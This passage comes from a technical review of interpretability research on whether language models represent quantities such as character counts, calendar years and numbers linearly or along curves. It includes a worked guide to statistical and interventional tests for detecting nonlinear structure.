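The curve also has *ripples*. The activation for one count is similar to those for neighbouring counts, points away from those somewhat further off, and becomes slightly similar again further still. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to limited space. If each activation resembled only its neighbours and were perpendicular to all the rest, the curve would need many dimensions. In a small example, they started with points on a circle that had this ideal pattern of similarity, and the same ripples appeared when they kept only the five most important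 dimensions. A straight line would take up even less space, but fitting 150 counts on it would require either a very long line or very small gaps between neighbours.

Bending also helps the model compare the current count with the width of the line. An attention layer contains several *heads*, each of which applies one linear map to the current token's activation and another to an earlier token's, and then takes the inner product of the results. If a count i and a line width k were positions on two straight lines through the origin, this product would be proportional to i·k. It would rise steadily with the count, with no peak near the end of the line. On a circle, with angles a·i and a·k, a head can rotate one of the two by an angle φ, and the product becomes

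cos(a(k − i) − φ).

This peaks when k − i = φ/a, so the head can respond to a particular number of remaining characters whatever the line width.

The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do much the same. In the residual stream, the directions for count and line width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's linear maps, the similarity was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. A single head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but different heads had different offsets, and their combined output forms a two-dimensional curve that distinguishes such cases.

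Interventions confirmed that the model uses the subspace and the positions along the curve. Removing the leading directions greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break. Each edit moved the activation to a different point on the curve, as Modell's steering did for release years.

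### Calendar years across centuries

Karkada and colleagues offer the most detailed explanation of why years should form a curve. Word embedding models, which assign one vector to each word, learn from how often words occur near each other. The researchers found that, relative to chance, how often two years occur together depends mainly on the gap between them and falls off roughly exponentially. They write this as

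C(Δ) = exp(−Δ/σ),

where Δ is the gap and σ sets how quickly the association fades. From this they derive the positions of the words. Each principal component is a wave in time, and the slower waves are larger. Months follow the same rule, but their waves join up at the end of the year to make a closed loop. The years form a curve with two ends. The predicted shapes closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

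If the embedding has enough dimensions to hold every wave, the formula implies that the squared distance between two years is 2 − 2·exp(−Δ/σ), which is about 2Δ/σ for small gaps. Two consecutive steps of equal length then cover about twice the squared distance of one, so by Pythagoras's theorem they are almost perpendicular, however short they are. The curve therefore has no tangent, and the argument from Taylor's theorem doesn't apply. A short stretch looks straight only if the faster waves are missing or too faint to measure.

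A linear probe can still estimate the year by adding waves together to approximate a straight line, as with longitude. Karkada and colleagues show that each additional wave makes the estimate more precise at first. When the number of components equals the number of training examples, however, the probe fits its training data almost perfectly and its error on new data peaks. By contrast, the straightness test in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* would find no common direction in the steps between consecutive years on a curve containing all the waves.

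Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence in which two months occur together from the training text, and the months kept their arrangement in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, which means the text still contains the order of the months. The result supports their account of where the geometry comes from, but it doesn't show whether a language model uses the curve for years.

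*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* has the widest stated range of these studies and does include an intervention, but it found a single direction that controls the choice of tense, which is simpler than a curve. It gave OLMo 2 7B prompts of the form "In [year], there", with years from 1000 to 4000. A sample from 1000 to 1900 could not reveal this direction because all of those years are in the past. Transplants from prompts without a year, such as "In summary there", failed. In early layers, however, transplants from four-digit numbers that weren't dates worked more than 90% of the time. The direction therefore seems to sort numbers that look like years, whether or not the text uses them as years. It could easily coexist with a curve that represents the specific year.

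*The Other Mind* compares three accounts of the distances between years in ten models: the difference in their logarithms, a version of this based on distance from a reference year, and the number of digits that differ. In the Llama models, the reference-year account fits worse than the logarithmic one in earlier layers but about equally well in later ones. In the Qwen models, the logarithmic pattern weakens as the reference-year pattern emerges. A model that represented only the distance from 2025 would put 2015 and 2035 in the same place, which a sample of only past years could not show. These comparisons measure how well each account fits, and don't show that the models use the logarithmic or the reference-year distance.

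### Codes that depend on magnitude

Some representations can't be described by one smooth curve. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small networks called GRUs to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. A GRU reads one token at a time and stores all its information about the sequence in a single vector. The smallest networks appear to use the same directions for every position, with a different magnitude for each, rather than the obvious linear solution of giving each position its own subspace.

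For example, a network could store the sequence b, d, a as

h = 1·e(b) + 0.1·e(d) + 0.01·e(a),

where e(b) is the vector for token b. The largest term determines the first output. The network then subtracts that term, which leaves d as the largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation*, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

They tested three explanations by editing the vector and checking whether the network's output changed as intended. The table gives the success rates for networks of different sizes.

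| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Same token directions, scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Researchers who studied only the largest network would have concluded that the code is linear, and so might researchers who varied the token at only one position, because each token has an ordinary direction at a fixed position. Comparing several positions shows that the same directions repeat with different magnitudes.

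The last row alone isn't enough to identify the code, because scaling also works in large networks that have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the scaled edit can imitate the way those networks store tokens. The case for the smallest networks therefore also rests on two other results. Linear probes and multilayer perceptrons failed to decode the whole sequence at once from networks of size 64, while a probe designed to remove one token at a time was almost perfect. The gates that control how much of each new token enters the vector also closed gradually across all coordinates, whereas in the largest network they closed sharply, at different positions for different coordinates.

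Whether this refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on the definition. In the example above, the network encodes "d in second place" by adding a fixed vector, so the code is linear in Garg and colleagues' sense, although a linear probe can't read it. But the code violates Olah's condition that a longer vector means a more intense version of the same feature, because making e(d) longer changes its position in the sequence. Lee and colleagues count it as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis. Nobody has yet shown that transformers use such a code, but Csordás and colleagues think it is possible because language models also have to fit many features into limited space.

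### Regions with their own directions

Researchers can also make use of local linearity by fitting a separate flat piece to each part of a curved shape. If a circle of radius 1 is cut into eight equal arcs, every arc stays within 0.08 of the straight line between its ends. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this for whole activation spaces with a *mixture of factor analysers*. It describes an activation h in region k as

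h = μ_k + W_k z + noise,

where μ_k is the region's centre, the columns of W_k are its local directions, and z gives the position along them. The method learns the centres and directions together. Shafran and colleagues used ten directions per region and 1,000 to 32,000 regions, and fitted them to 100 million activations from each of several layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

Some regions covered a broad topic such as films, while others contained a single word in different contexts. In a region for films, the local directions separated genres, and in one for the word "National" they separated the word's uses. Someone who sampled only one region could mistakenly conclude that its directions apply everywhere. Larger concepts, such as emotions, covered several neighbouring regions.

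The fit doesn't show that activations form separate clusters, because the method would also divide a smooth curve into regions. The researcher chooses the number of regions, which affects what they look like. As the number grew, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, but Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000 regions.

Experiments suggest that the regions' centres and local directions are good places to intervene. Moving an activation part of the way towards a region's centre usually steered the model better than adding a vector from a sparse autoencoder, and typically scored about twice as high for coherence and relevance. The mixture also beat a strong supervised baseline on five of eight tasks that test how well a method locates the part of an activation that controls a given behaviour. These results don't show that the network itself treats each region as a unit. Activation plateaus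 would be more direct evidence of that.

### What linear methods still capture

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they record many neurons during movement. *Embodied sensorimotor control* explains that they often use PCA and related linear methods to find a few patterns of joint activity, which define a flat surface within the space of all possible activity. Since these methods can only return flat surfaces, finding one isn't evidence that the activity is flat. If an animal repeats one simple movement, its neural activity may cover only a small piece of a curved surface, so recording more varied behaviour is a better test for curvature. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) reports a structure that persists across several behaviours. The activity could still be curved, because a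 flat subspace shared by several movements can contain a curved surface.

The best defence of linear methods in language models is that each of these curved features lies in a small linear subspace. The circle of days needs two dimensions, and the character count needs about six. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense. Their study and the character-counting study by Gurnee and colleagues both used PCA and linear probes to locate the shapes, then edited linear subspaces to test them. In the counting study, the model's final decision about whether to break the line was also close to linear. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, that boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC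 of 0.91.

The weak linear representation hypothesis is consistent with curved and clustered representations. A researcher can erase the character count by removing its subspace, without knowing the shape inside. But changing the count from 42 to 60 requires the positions of those two counts on the curve, and knowing the subspace isn't enough to locate them.

Activations as a whole can also span a large subspace even when each feature lies in a small one. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured both the local and the global number of dimensions of activations in Pythia, Llama and Mistral models. They estimated the local number from the ratio of each activation's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. If the activations locally fill D dimensions, this ratio exceeds r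 for a fraction r⁻ᴰ of points. With ten dimensions, it exceeds 1.1 for 39% of points. For the global number, they counted the PCA directions needed to account for 99% of the variance.

The local number of dimensions was around ten regardless of model size, while the global number was around a thousand and grew in proportion to the length of the activation vector. The few directions found near one activation therefore can't describe the whole space. The difference between the two numbers could come from one curved surface that bends through many dimensions, or from many separate features that each occupy a small flat subspace, so the measurements don't refute the defence of linear methods.

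## How to test for nonlinear structure over a wide range

Researchers found the circle of months and the curve of character counts because they sampled the whole range of each quantity. But a wide range also brings in longer numbers, rarer words and perhaps a second mechanism, any of which can look like curvature. The tests below are best run in order, starting with the one that takes the least work and ending with an intervention.

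| Test | Sense of "linear" it examines |
|---|---|
| Residual plot, squared term, RESET, rainbow test | linear readability, or even spacing along a chosen direction |
| Comparison of targets (x, √x, log x) | the same |
| Test for breaks | the same |
| Probes on separate sub-ranges | linear readability |
| Path length, angles, PCA arch, dimension | straightness |
| RSA | even spacing |
| Sweep of an intervention | proportional response |

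### Choosing the range and the values

The width of the range should depend on the curve the researcher wants to rule out. Over a range of width h, a straight line fitted to a curve f loses about (h·f″/f′)²/60 of the variance, so h·|f″/f′| needs to be large enough to make the loss detectable with the planned number of samples. When h·|f″/f′| is 1, the loss is just under 2%. To reach 1 for the logarithm of the calendar year, the latest year must be three times the earliest, as in 670 to 2010. For the logarithm of the number of years before 2025, 1965 to 2005 is enough. The ratio is unreliable at an inflection point, because f″ is zero there.

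Ecologists have a similar rule. A plant species is usually most abundant at some preferred level of moisture and becomes less abundant on either side, so its abundance curve is shaped like a hill. Ter Braak and Prentice point out in *A Theory of Gradient Analysis* that a short section of such a hill looks straight. They measure the sampled range, or gradient, in standard deviations (SD) of a typical species' curve, which rises and falls over about 4 SD. They recommend linear methods such as PCA below about 1.5 SD and methods designed for hill-shaped responses above 3 SD. Between these values, both work.

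The features that Gurnee and colleagues found for character count also have hill-shaped responses. If a feature is active from 35 to 55 characters, one SD is roughly 5 characters. By the ecologists' rule, linear methods would suit a sample spanning 7 or 8 characters, but not one spanning more than about 15.

A peak near the edge of the sampled range may look like a steady slope. Rydgren, Økland and Økland found that hill-shaped models were less likely to emerge for species concentrated near the end of a gradient. A sample should therefore extend well beyond the values of most interest.

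It's best to draw two samples from the range, one with values spaced evenly and one with values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and fit a line to each. The best-fitting line depends on the spacing only if the relation is nonlinear, so comparing the two slopes tests for nonlinearity. For a logarithmic function of inputs from 1 to 1,000, the slope is 2.3 times as steep with logarithmic spacing as with even spacing.

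The prompt and the number of tokens should stay the same across the range where possible. Word frequency is harder to control. In about six million whole numbers from web text, Cacioli found that frequency falls roughly as x to the power −0.77. Log-frequency is then roughly linear in log(x), so a direction that encodes only how common a number is would look like a logarithmic number line. Cacioli's matched nouns are one control. Another is to include numbers that are unusually common for their size, such as 500, and add log-frequency to the regression as a second predictor.

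### A test case

Suppose an activation's position along one direction is z = log(x) + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise of that size has the same effect as changing x by about 10%. One researcher samples 100 values of x between 100 and 200, and another samples 100 values between 1 and 1,000. The table gives the expected results, calculated from the formulas.

| | 100–200, even | 1–1,000, even | 1–1,000, logarithmic |
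|---|---|---|---|
| R² with x | 0.790 | 0.761 | 0.617 |
| R² with √x | 0.795 | 0.895 | 0.843 |
| R² with log(x) | 0.796 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Chance of detection, squared term | 41% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Chance of detection, RESET | 32% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Chance of detection, rainbow test | 7% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

### Tests on the residuals

These tests start by fitting a least-squares line, z = a + bx. If z is the reading of a probe trained to predict x, the tests measure how well x can be read out linearly. If z is the projection onto a direction chosen without using x, such as the first PCA direction of the averages for each value, they measure spacing along that direction. In both cases, z must come from examples that were not used to choose the direction.

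The first step is to plot the residuals against x. Ramsey (1969), in *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis*, showed that many kinds of wrong model leave residuals that are normally distributed but have averages other than zero. A histogram of all the residuals can therefore look normal even when the model is wrong, so averaging them within narrow bands of x is more useful. Regional residual plots formalise this idea by testing subsets of the range. *Regional residual plots for assessing the fit of linear regression models* (2006) recommends them especially for locating where a line fails to fit.

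The squared-term test responds to a single bend. Ramsey's RESET test is more general. Its usual form, as lmtest's *RESET Test* describes it, has three steps:

1. Fit the line and compute the fitted values ẑ.
2. Fit a larger model that adds ẑ² and ẑ³ as predictors.
3. Compute F = ((S₀ − S₁)/2)/(S₁/(n − k − 2)), where S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared residuals before and after the addition, n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in the first model. A large F means that the added terms improved the fit by more than chance would.

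With x as the only predictor, RESET is equivalent to adding x² and x³. In the test case it detects the curve less often than the squared term alone, because the cubed term explains almost no additional variation over 100–200. RESET is more useful when the regression also includes token count and log-frequency, since it still needs only two extra terms. The documentation for PanelBox, a statistics library, warns that RESET doesn't detect a missing linear predictor, so a regression that omits frequency could pass even if frequency accounts for the whole relation. It also warns that the powers can be highly correlated with the original predictors, which makes the test unreliable, and suggests using a single power in that case.

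The *rainbow test* turns local linearity into a test. Utts (1982), in *The rainbow test for lack of fit in regression*, proposed comparing the fit on central observations with the fit on all of them. As lmtest's *Rainbow Test* explains, a line can fit well in the middle of the data even when the true relation is curved. If S and S_c are the sums of squared residuals for all n observations and for the central n_c, each with its own line, the statistic is

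F = ((S − S_c)/(n − n_c))/(S_c/(n_c − k)).

By default, the central part in the rainbow test contains half the observations. F is about 1 if one line fits the whole range. In the test case it is typically about 1.06 over 100–200, far below the 1.61 needed to reject linearity at the 5% level, and about 38 over 1–1,000 with even spacing. The test does badly on the short range because it checks for any difference between the centre and the ends, which spreads its sensitivity over many possible shapes. The documentation for statsmodels, another statistics library, lists this breadth as the test's strength. The test is also poor at detecting small ripples, because they worsen the fit in the middle as much as at the ends.

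### How much curvature matters

No real relation is exactly linear, so with enough data these tests will reject every linear model. The noncentrality of the squared-term test grows in proportion to the number of observations, and with about 260 values the test would detect the logarithm most of the time even over the range 100–200. A rejection is therefore of little use unless the researcher decided beforehand how large a departure from linearity would matter.

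The margin should match the claim. For even spacing, a natural measure is the change in slope from one end of the range to the other, as a fraction of the slope at the centre. Suppose a researcher is willing to ignore a change of up to 20%. In the 100–200 sample, the squared-term model's average estimate is a 69% fall in slope, with a 95% confidence interval from a 146% fall to a 9% rise. The interval includes both no change and changes far outside the margin, so the experiment was inconclusive. A researcher who only checked whether the squared term was significant would probably have reported a linear encoding.

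With 100,000 values over the same range, the interval for the fall narrows to between 66% and 71%, which clearly rules out even spacing within the margin. But linear readability depends on how far the line misses the curve, which is typically only 2.6 units of x. Someone who wants a probe for numbers between 100 and 200 and can tolerate an error of 5 could call the same representation linear. Neither conclusion applies to values outside the range.

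Researchers can set such thresholds before they see the data, so that they can't adjust them to suit the result. Cacioli, for example, publicly registered the hypotheses and pass criteria before collecting any data. A threshold chosen in advance can still be bad, as Cacioli's 0.20 cut-off for investigating periodic patterns was.

### Comparing x, log(x) and powers of x

A relationship can be nonlinear without being logarithmic, so the next step after rejecting a linear fit is to fit several targets and compare their R² on held-out data. In the test case, the R² values for x, √x and log(x) differ by less than 0.01 over the short range, so sampling error would often determine which target appears to fit best. The differences in R² are clear over the range 1–1,000.

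It is harder to tell a logarithm from a small power of x. If x is spread evenly from near zero and z = log(x) without noise, the R² for the target xᵖ is

R² = (2p + 1)/(p + 1)².

This gives 0.75 for x and 0.89 for √x, but 0.992 for x to the power 0.1. Cacioli let the power vary when fitting the distances between numbers and got an exponent of about 0.01, which is practically logarithmic. That estimate still depends on the assumption that some power of x describes the whole range.

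Held-out data should include values of x that the fit never used, as well as new prompts for values it did use. Applying the comparison to one direction at a time is also useful, since probes that use every coordinate may predict both x and log(x) well.

All the candidates may be wrong. Estima's *Testing Functional Form* notes that tests of logarithms against raw values can reject both or accept both. To avoid accepting the least bad of several wrong shapes, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared six named shapes, including a line, a circle and a helix, with a generic baseline, a cubic polynomial. They accepted a shape only if the evidence for it was at least about 150 times as strong as for the cubic, and they required a much higher ratio when a quantity took six or fewer values. In three language models doing two-digit arithmetic, the best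 shape in every strongly supported comparison was either a *torus*, built from two circles, or a *ribbon*, a helix that steadily widens or narrows as the value grows.

Their method can only discover shapes on the list, which didn't include a logarithm. The cubic baseline would largely absorb a smooth logarithmic trend over a modest range, so these results don't establish how numbers are spaced.

If no target fits well, a degree-2 probe is a sensible next step. Lee and Kondor found that a degree-2 probe using only a few products of individual coordinates failed after a change of coordinates, while a full degree-2 probe scored the same as before. A gain from degree 2 is evidence only about what a probe can read from the representation.

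### Breaks and second mechanisms

A more serious objection is that a wide range may mix separate mechanisms. A model might handle one-digit numbers differently from three-digit numbers, or past years differently from future ones. A smooth curve fitted across the boundary would then describe neither mechanism accurately.

Suppose a direction encodes only the number of digits in x. With logarithmically spaced values from 1 to 999, log(x) predicts this direction with an R² of 0.89. Adding the square of log(x) wouldn't improve the fit, because the jumps at 10 and 100 are the same size and lie symmetrically on the logarithmic scale. An analyst who had compared only x, √x and log(x) would conclude that the encoding was logarithmic.

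A test for a break adds a variable that is 0 below a candidate boundary k and 1 from k upwards:

z = a + b·log(x) + c·1[x ≥ k].

If c is clearly different from zero, the position jumps at k. Letting b differ on the two sides of k also tests for a kink. The best candidates for k come from outside the data, such as 10 and 100, where the number of digits changes, the point where the tokenizer starts to split numbers, or the current year. If the analyst instead tries every possible boundary and keeps the best, a large jump will appear somewhere by chance. To account for this, the analyst can run the same search on data simulated from the smooth model and see how large the best jump usually is.

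A narrow window around k helps separate a jump from a smooth curve, because the change due to the curve shrinks in proportion to the window while the jump stays the same size. A logarithm rises by only 0.02 between 99 and 101, so a large difference between the averages for those numbers must come from something else. Between 110 and 990, a logarithm rises by 2.2 while the number of digits stays at three. Measuring the slope separately for numbers of each length therefore distinguishes a logarithmic encoding from a count of digits, although not from a code that combines the count with the leading digit.

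Another possibility is that the curve comes from a related concept. Kumar and colleagues tested this by listing related concepts in advance, removing the directions that encode them and fitting the shapes again. They call a shape *owned* if its advantage over the baseline rises after the removal and *inherited* otherwise. The shape was owned in 19% of the 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing.

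The high share of inherited shapes is partly a result of how the test works. In 23 × 17, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7, so removing the product of the units digits can also remove the last digit, even if the model uses both. A study of numbers could remove the directions for digit count and frequency before refitting the logarithm. The result would be informative if the logarithm still fit, but ambiguous if it didn't.

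### Separate probes for separate parts of the range

A linear probe trained on the whole range may not show how much the best weights vary across it. To check, a researcher can divide the range into parts, train a probe on each, and compare the probes' weight directions and their accuracy on the other parts.

Comparing the probes' directions requires a baseline, because even probes trained on different samples from the same part of the range won't agree perfectly. If probes trained on different parts are less similar than probes trained on two random halves of one part, the relation between the activation and the quantity changes along the range. The manifold could still be straight, because a probe's weights also depend on the noise, which may vary along the range too.

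The classifier that Gurnee and colleagues trained on 150 character counts divides the range as finely as possible, with a separate weight vector for each count. Six PCA directions captured 82% of the variance in those vectors. The output for each count peaked near that count, fell, and then rose slightly again further away, which matches the ripples in the average activations.

A probe can transfer poorly between parts of the range even without curvature, because least squares pulls predictions from noisy activations towards the average. In the test case, a probe fitted on 100–150 predicts about 159 when x is 200. An evenly spaced encoding with the same noise and a similar slope would give 168, so most of the shortfall comes from this effect. Predicting z from x instead avoids it. The fitted slope is then 1.4 times as large over 100–150 as over 150–200, a difference that 100 noisy observations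 can't establish. Over 1–1,000, with evenly spaced values of x, the slope is 4.3 times as large in the lower half as in the upper half.

### Is the path straight?

None of the tests so far can establish that the manifold is straight. Tests of straightness start by averaging the activations for each value of x, which reduces the influence of everything else in them.

One test compares the straight-line distance between two averages with the distance along the manifold. The ratio is 1 for a straight path. For two points on a circle separated by an angle θ in radians, it is

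θ/(2·sin(θ/2)) ≈ 1 + θ²/24.

On a circle, the ratio of arc length to chord length is only 1.01 for points 30 degrees apart, but 1.57 for points 180 degrees apart. Nearby points are therefore of little use for this test. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general result that, on a manifold of bounded curvature, straight interpolation approximates the shortest path well between close points but may fail between distant ones.

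When x is unknown or has several dimensions, researchers have to estimate the path from the activations. *Curveball Steering* (2026) does this with a set of neural networks that learn a lower-dimensional version of the data. A simpler method connects each activation to its nearest neighbours and adds up the steps along the shortest route, but the result depends on how many neighbours are used. In *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026), the average ratio in four models fell from about 2.4 with 10 neighbours to 1.8 with 30, although mostly the same groups had the higher ratios.

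Noise also inflates the ratio. Suppose the averages for 11 consecutive values lie on a straight line, one unit apart, and noise shifts each average by one unit, at right angles to the line and to all the other shifts. Neighbouring averages are now √3 units apart, so the path is 17.3 units long, while its ends are 10.1 units apart. The ratio is 1.7 even though the underlying path is straight.

The angles between successive steps have the same problem. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses these angles to measure how activations bend from token to token, with 0 degrees for a straight path. The same measure works for successive values of x. In the noisy example, successive steps are at 90 degrees, which is also what Karkada and colleagues' theory implies for years when the activations contain every wave. Two independent sets of prompts can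 separate the cases. Taking the dot product of a step measured in one set and the next step measured in the other removes the effect of the noise on average. The squared length of each step can be estimated in the same way, from its measurements in the two sets, and together these give a corrected angle. This angle is 0 degrees for the noisy straight line and stays near 90 for the curve.

A ratio above 1 could also reflect a flat space in which some directions matter more than others. *PersonaManifold* (2026) separates the two explanations by comparing ordinary distance, distance with the directions rescaled, distances along a curved surface, and distances that combine rescaling with curvature. If rescaling alone predicts the model's behaviour as well as the curved distances do, there is little reason to assume curvature.

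PCA is a quicker check. If the path is curved, plotting the second component against the first often produces an *arch*, with both ends on one side and the middle on the other. Ter Braak and Prentice explain the arch in correspondence analysis, a relative of PCA, as the first axis folded in half. The folded axis has no linear correlation with the original but still separates the middle of the range from the ends, so it appears as a new axis. They also warn that over a wide range PCA can scramble the order of the samples along the first axis, which they call the *horseshoe effect*. An arch is therefore evidence of a bent path and doesn't mean that the model represents a second quantity. Dividing every activation by its length can also create an arch, because it turns a straight line that misses the origin into an arc.

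The first principal component can explain most of the variance even when the averages don't follow a straight path. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) found that the first PCA direction captured more than 90% of the variance in the averages for bracket nesting depth. But in the one model and layer whose similarities they plot, depth 0 pointed in a direction of its own and depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. This is closer to a step than to a number line, which a plot of the averages would show but the 90% figure doesn't.

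Bassi and Tomar labelled numbers from web text by order of magnitude, from 0 to 8. These numbers needed four or five directions to reach 90% and showed no clear order. Ridge probes had an R² above 0.93 on training data but only 0.54 to 0.69 on test data at the best layer. The scattered averages may therefore reflect the varied texts around the numbers as well as a curved representation. Repeating the analysis with a fixed prompt would help separate these two effects.

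The last check compares linear with intrinsic dimension. A single quantity traces a path with one intrinsic dimension, so if describing the averages takes several PCA directions, and the extra ones reappear in a second set of prompts, the path must bend. The *participation ratio* measures linear dimension without a cut-off for the number of directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the PCA directions, the ratio is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …), which equals 1 for a straight line and 2 for a circle. The comparison is much less informative for activations from ordinary text, such as those Lee and colleagues studied, because these activations vary in many other respects.

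The test case should pass every one of these tests apart from noise. It is logarithmic but perfectly straight.

### RSA as a test of spacing

RSA can detect the uneven spacing in the test case without first choosing a direction. The predicted distance between two values is |g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)|, where g(x) is x for even spacing and log(x) for logarithmic spacing. In the noiseless test case, logarithmic differences fit perfectly. Plain differences have an R² of 0.98 over 100–200, but over 1–1,000 their R² is 0.53 with evenly spaced inputs and 0.35 with logarithmically spaced inputs. Over a short range, RSA is therefore no better than the other methods at distinguishing the two kinds of spacing.

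The distances aren't independent, because each value contributes to many pairs. Cacioli's 26 numbers give 325 distances but only 26 independent points. The *Mantel test* accounts for this by repeatedly shuffling the labels of the values and recomputing the correlation. Cacioli used 10,000 shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one.

A significant Mantel test shows only that some relation exists. In the test case, plain differences would pass it easily over 1–1,000, even though the encoding is logarithmic. Cacioli therefore also required the logarithm to have a higher correlation and a better AIC, a score that balances fit against complexity. The usual AIC formula assumes independent observations, so applying it to 325 overlapping distances exaggerates the evidence. A fairer comparison would leave out values, along with all their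 distances, and check how often the logarithm still fits better.

Cacioli acknowledges that any smooth compression of large values would produce similar correlations. RSA also can't distinguish a straight but compressed path from a curved one, so the tests of straightness are still needed.

### From small interventions to large ones

Proportional response requires an intervention. Let F(h) be a numerical output, such as the average of the years the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. The test has four steps:

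1. Choose a starting value of x and a direction u, and compute the first-order prediction α·∇F(h)·u for a push of size α.
2. Measure F(h + αu) − F(h) for pushes from very small to as large as the natural range of the activations, in both directions.
3. Divide the measured change by the prediction. The ratio stays at 1 if the response is proportional.
4. Repeat from several starting values. If the response is the same everywhere along the range, a push of a given size has the same effect from each.

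If the prediction is close to zero, the activation may lie on a plateau, and comparing the curves directly is better than dividing by such a small number. Pushes of the same length in random directions provide a baseline. Large pushes also require checking that the activation still resembles natural ones.

Suppose that later layers recover x in the test case by taking an exponential. From x = 10, the linear prediction is accurate to about 5% for a push of 0.1, but a push of 2.3 raises the output by about 90, compared with a prediction of 23. From x = 1,000, both the effects and the predictions are a hundred times as large, so the ratio of effect to prediction is the same for each push. If the analyst measures the logarithm of the output instead, every ratio is 1 and the slope is the same from every starting point. A claim that the response is proportional to the push therefore has to state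 the scale on which the output is measured.

Testing too narrow a range of strengths can mislead in the same way as testing too narrow a range of x. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) steered models towards various personas with coefficients from 1 to 20. Expression of the trait rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while the coherence of the text fell throughout. Testing only the lowest strengths could have shown a roughly linear increase, and testing only high strengths would have suggested that the vector suppresses the trait.

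To show that a response is proportional, the predicted effects must match the measured effects in size as well as correlate with them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) assumes that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference between two average activations, and uses this to predict how well each of 14 directions should steer at strengths that cause equal side effects. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six combinations of concept and model, but in Gemma they were consistently too low.

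The sweep is worth running even when the geometry is clear. Cacioli found logarithmic distances for durations and lengths in two models, but both did no better than guessing (47–50% correct) when asked which of two was larger. Kumar and colleagues found that changing only the directions a shape occupies had about 61% of the effect of changing all the directions their probe used. Shapes that a quantity owned affected the output about as often as shapes it inherited from another quantity, so a successful intervention doesn't show which quantity a shape belongs to. Only 46 of their 1,330 combinations met all their criteria for decodability, shape, ownership and causal use.

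Their interventions did not move activations along the shape. To find out how a model responds to the quantity itself, the researcher should repeat the sweep along the path through the average activations for 10, 20, 50 and 100, and compare the outputs with those from pushing the activation in a straight line. If the output follows x smoothly along the path but jumps or stalls on the straight line, the cause may be a bend in the representation. If it jumps in the same places on both routes, the later layers are the more likely cause.
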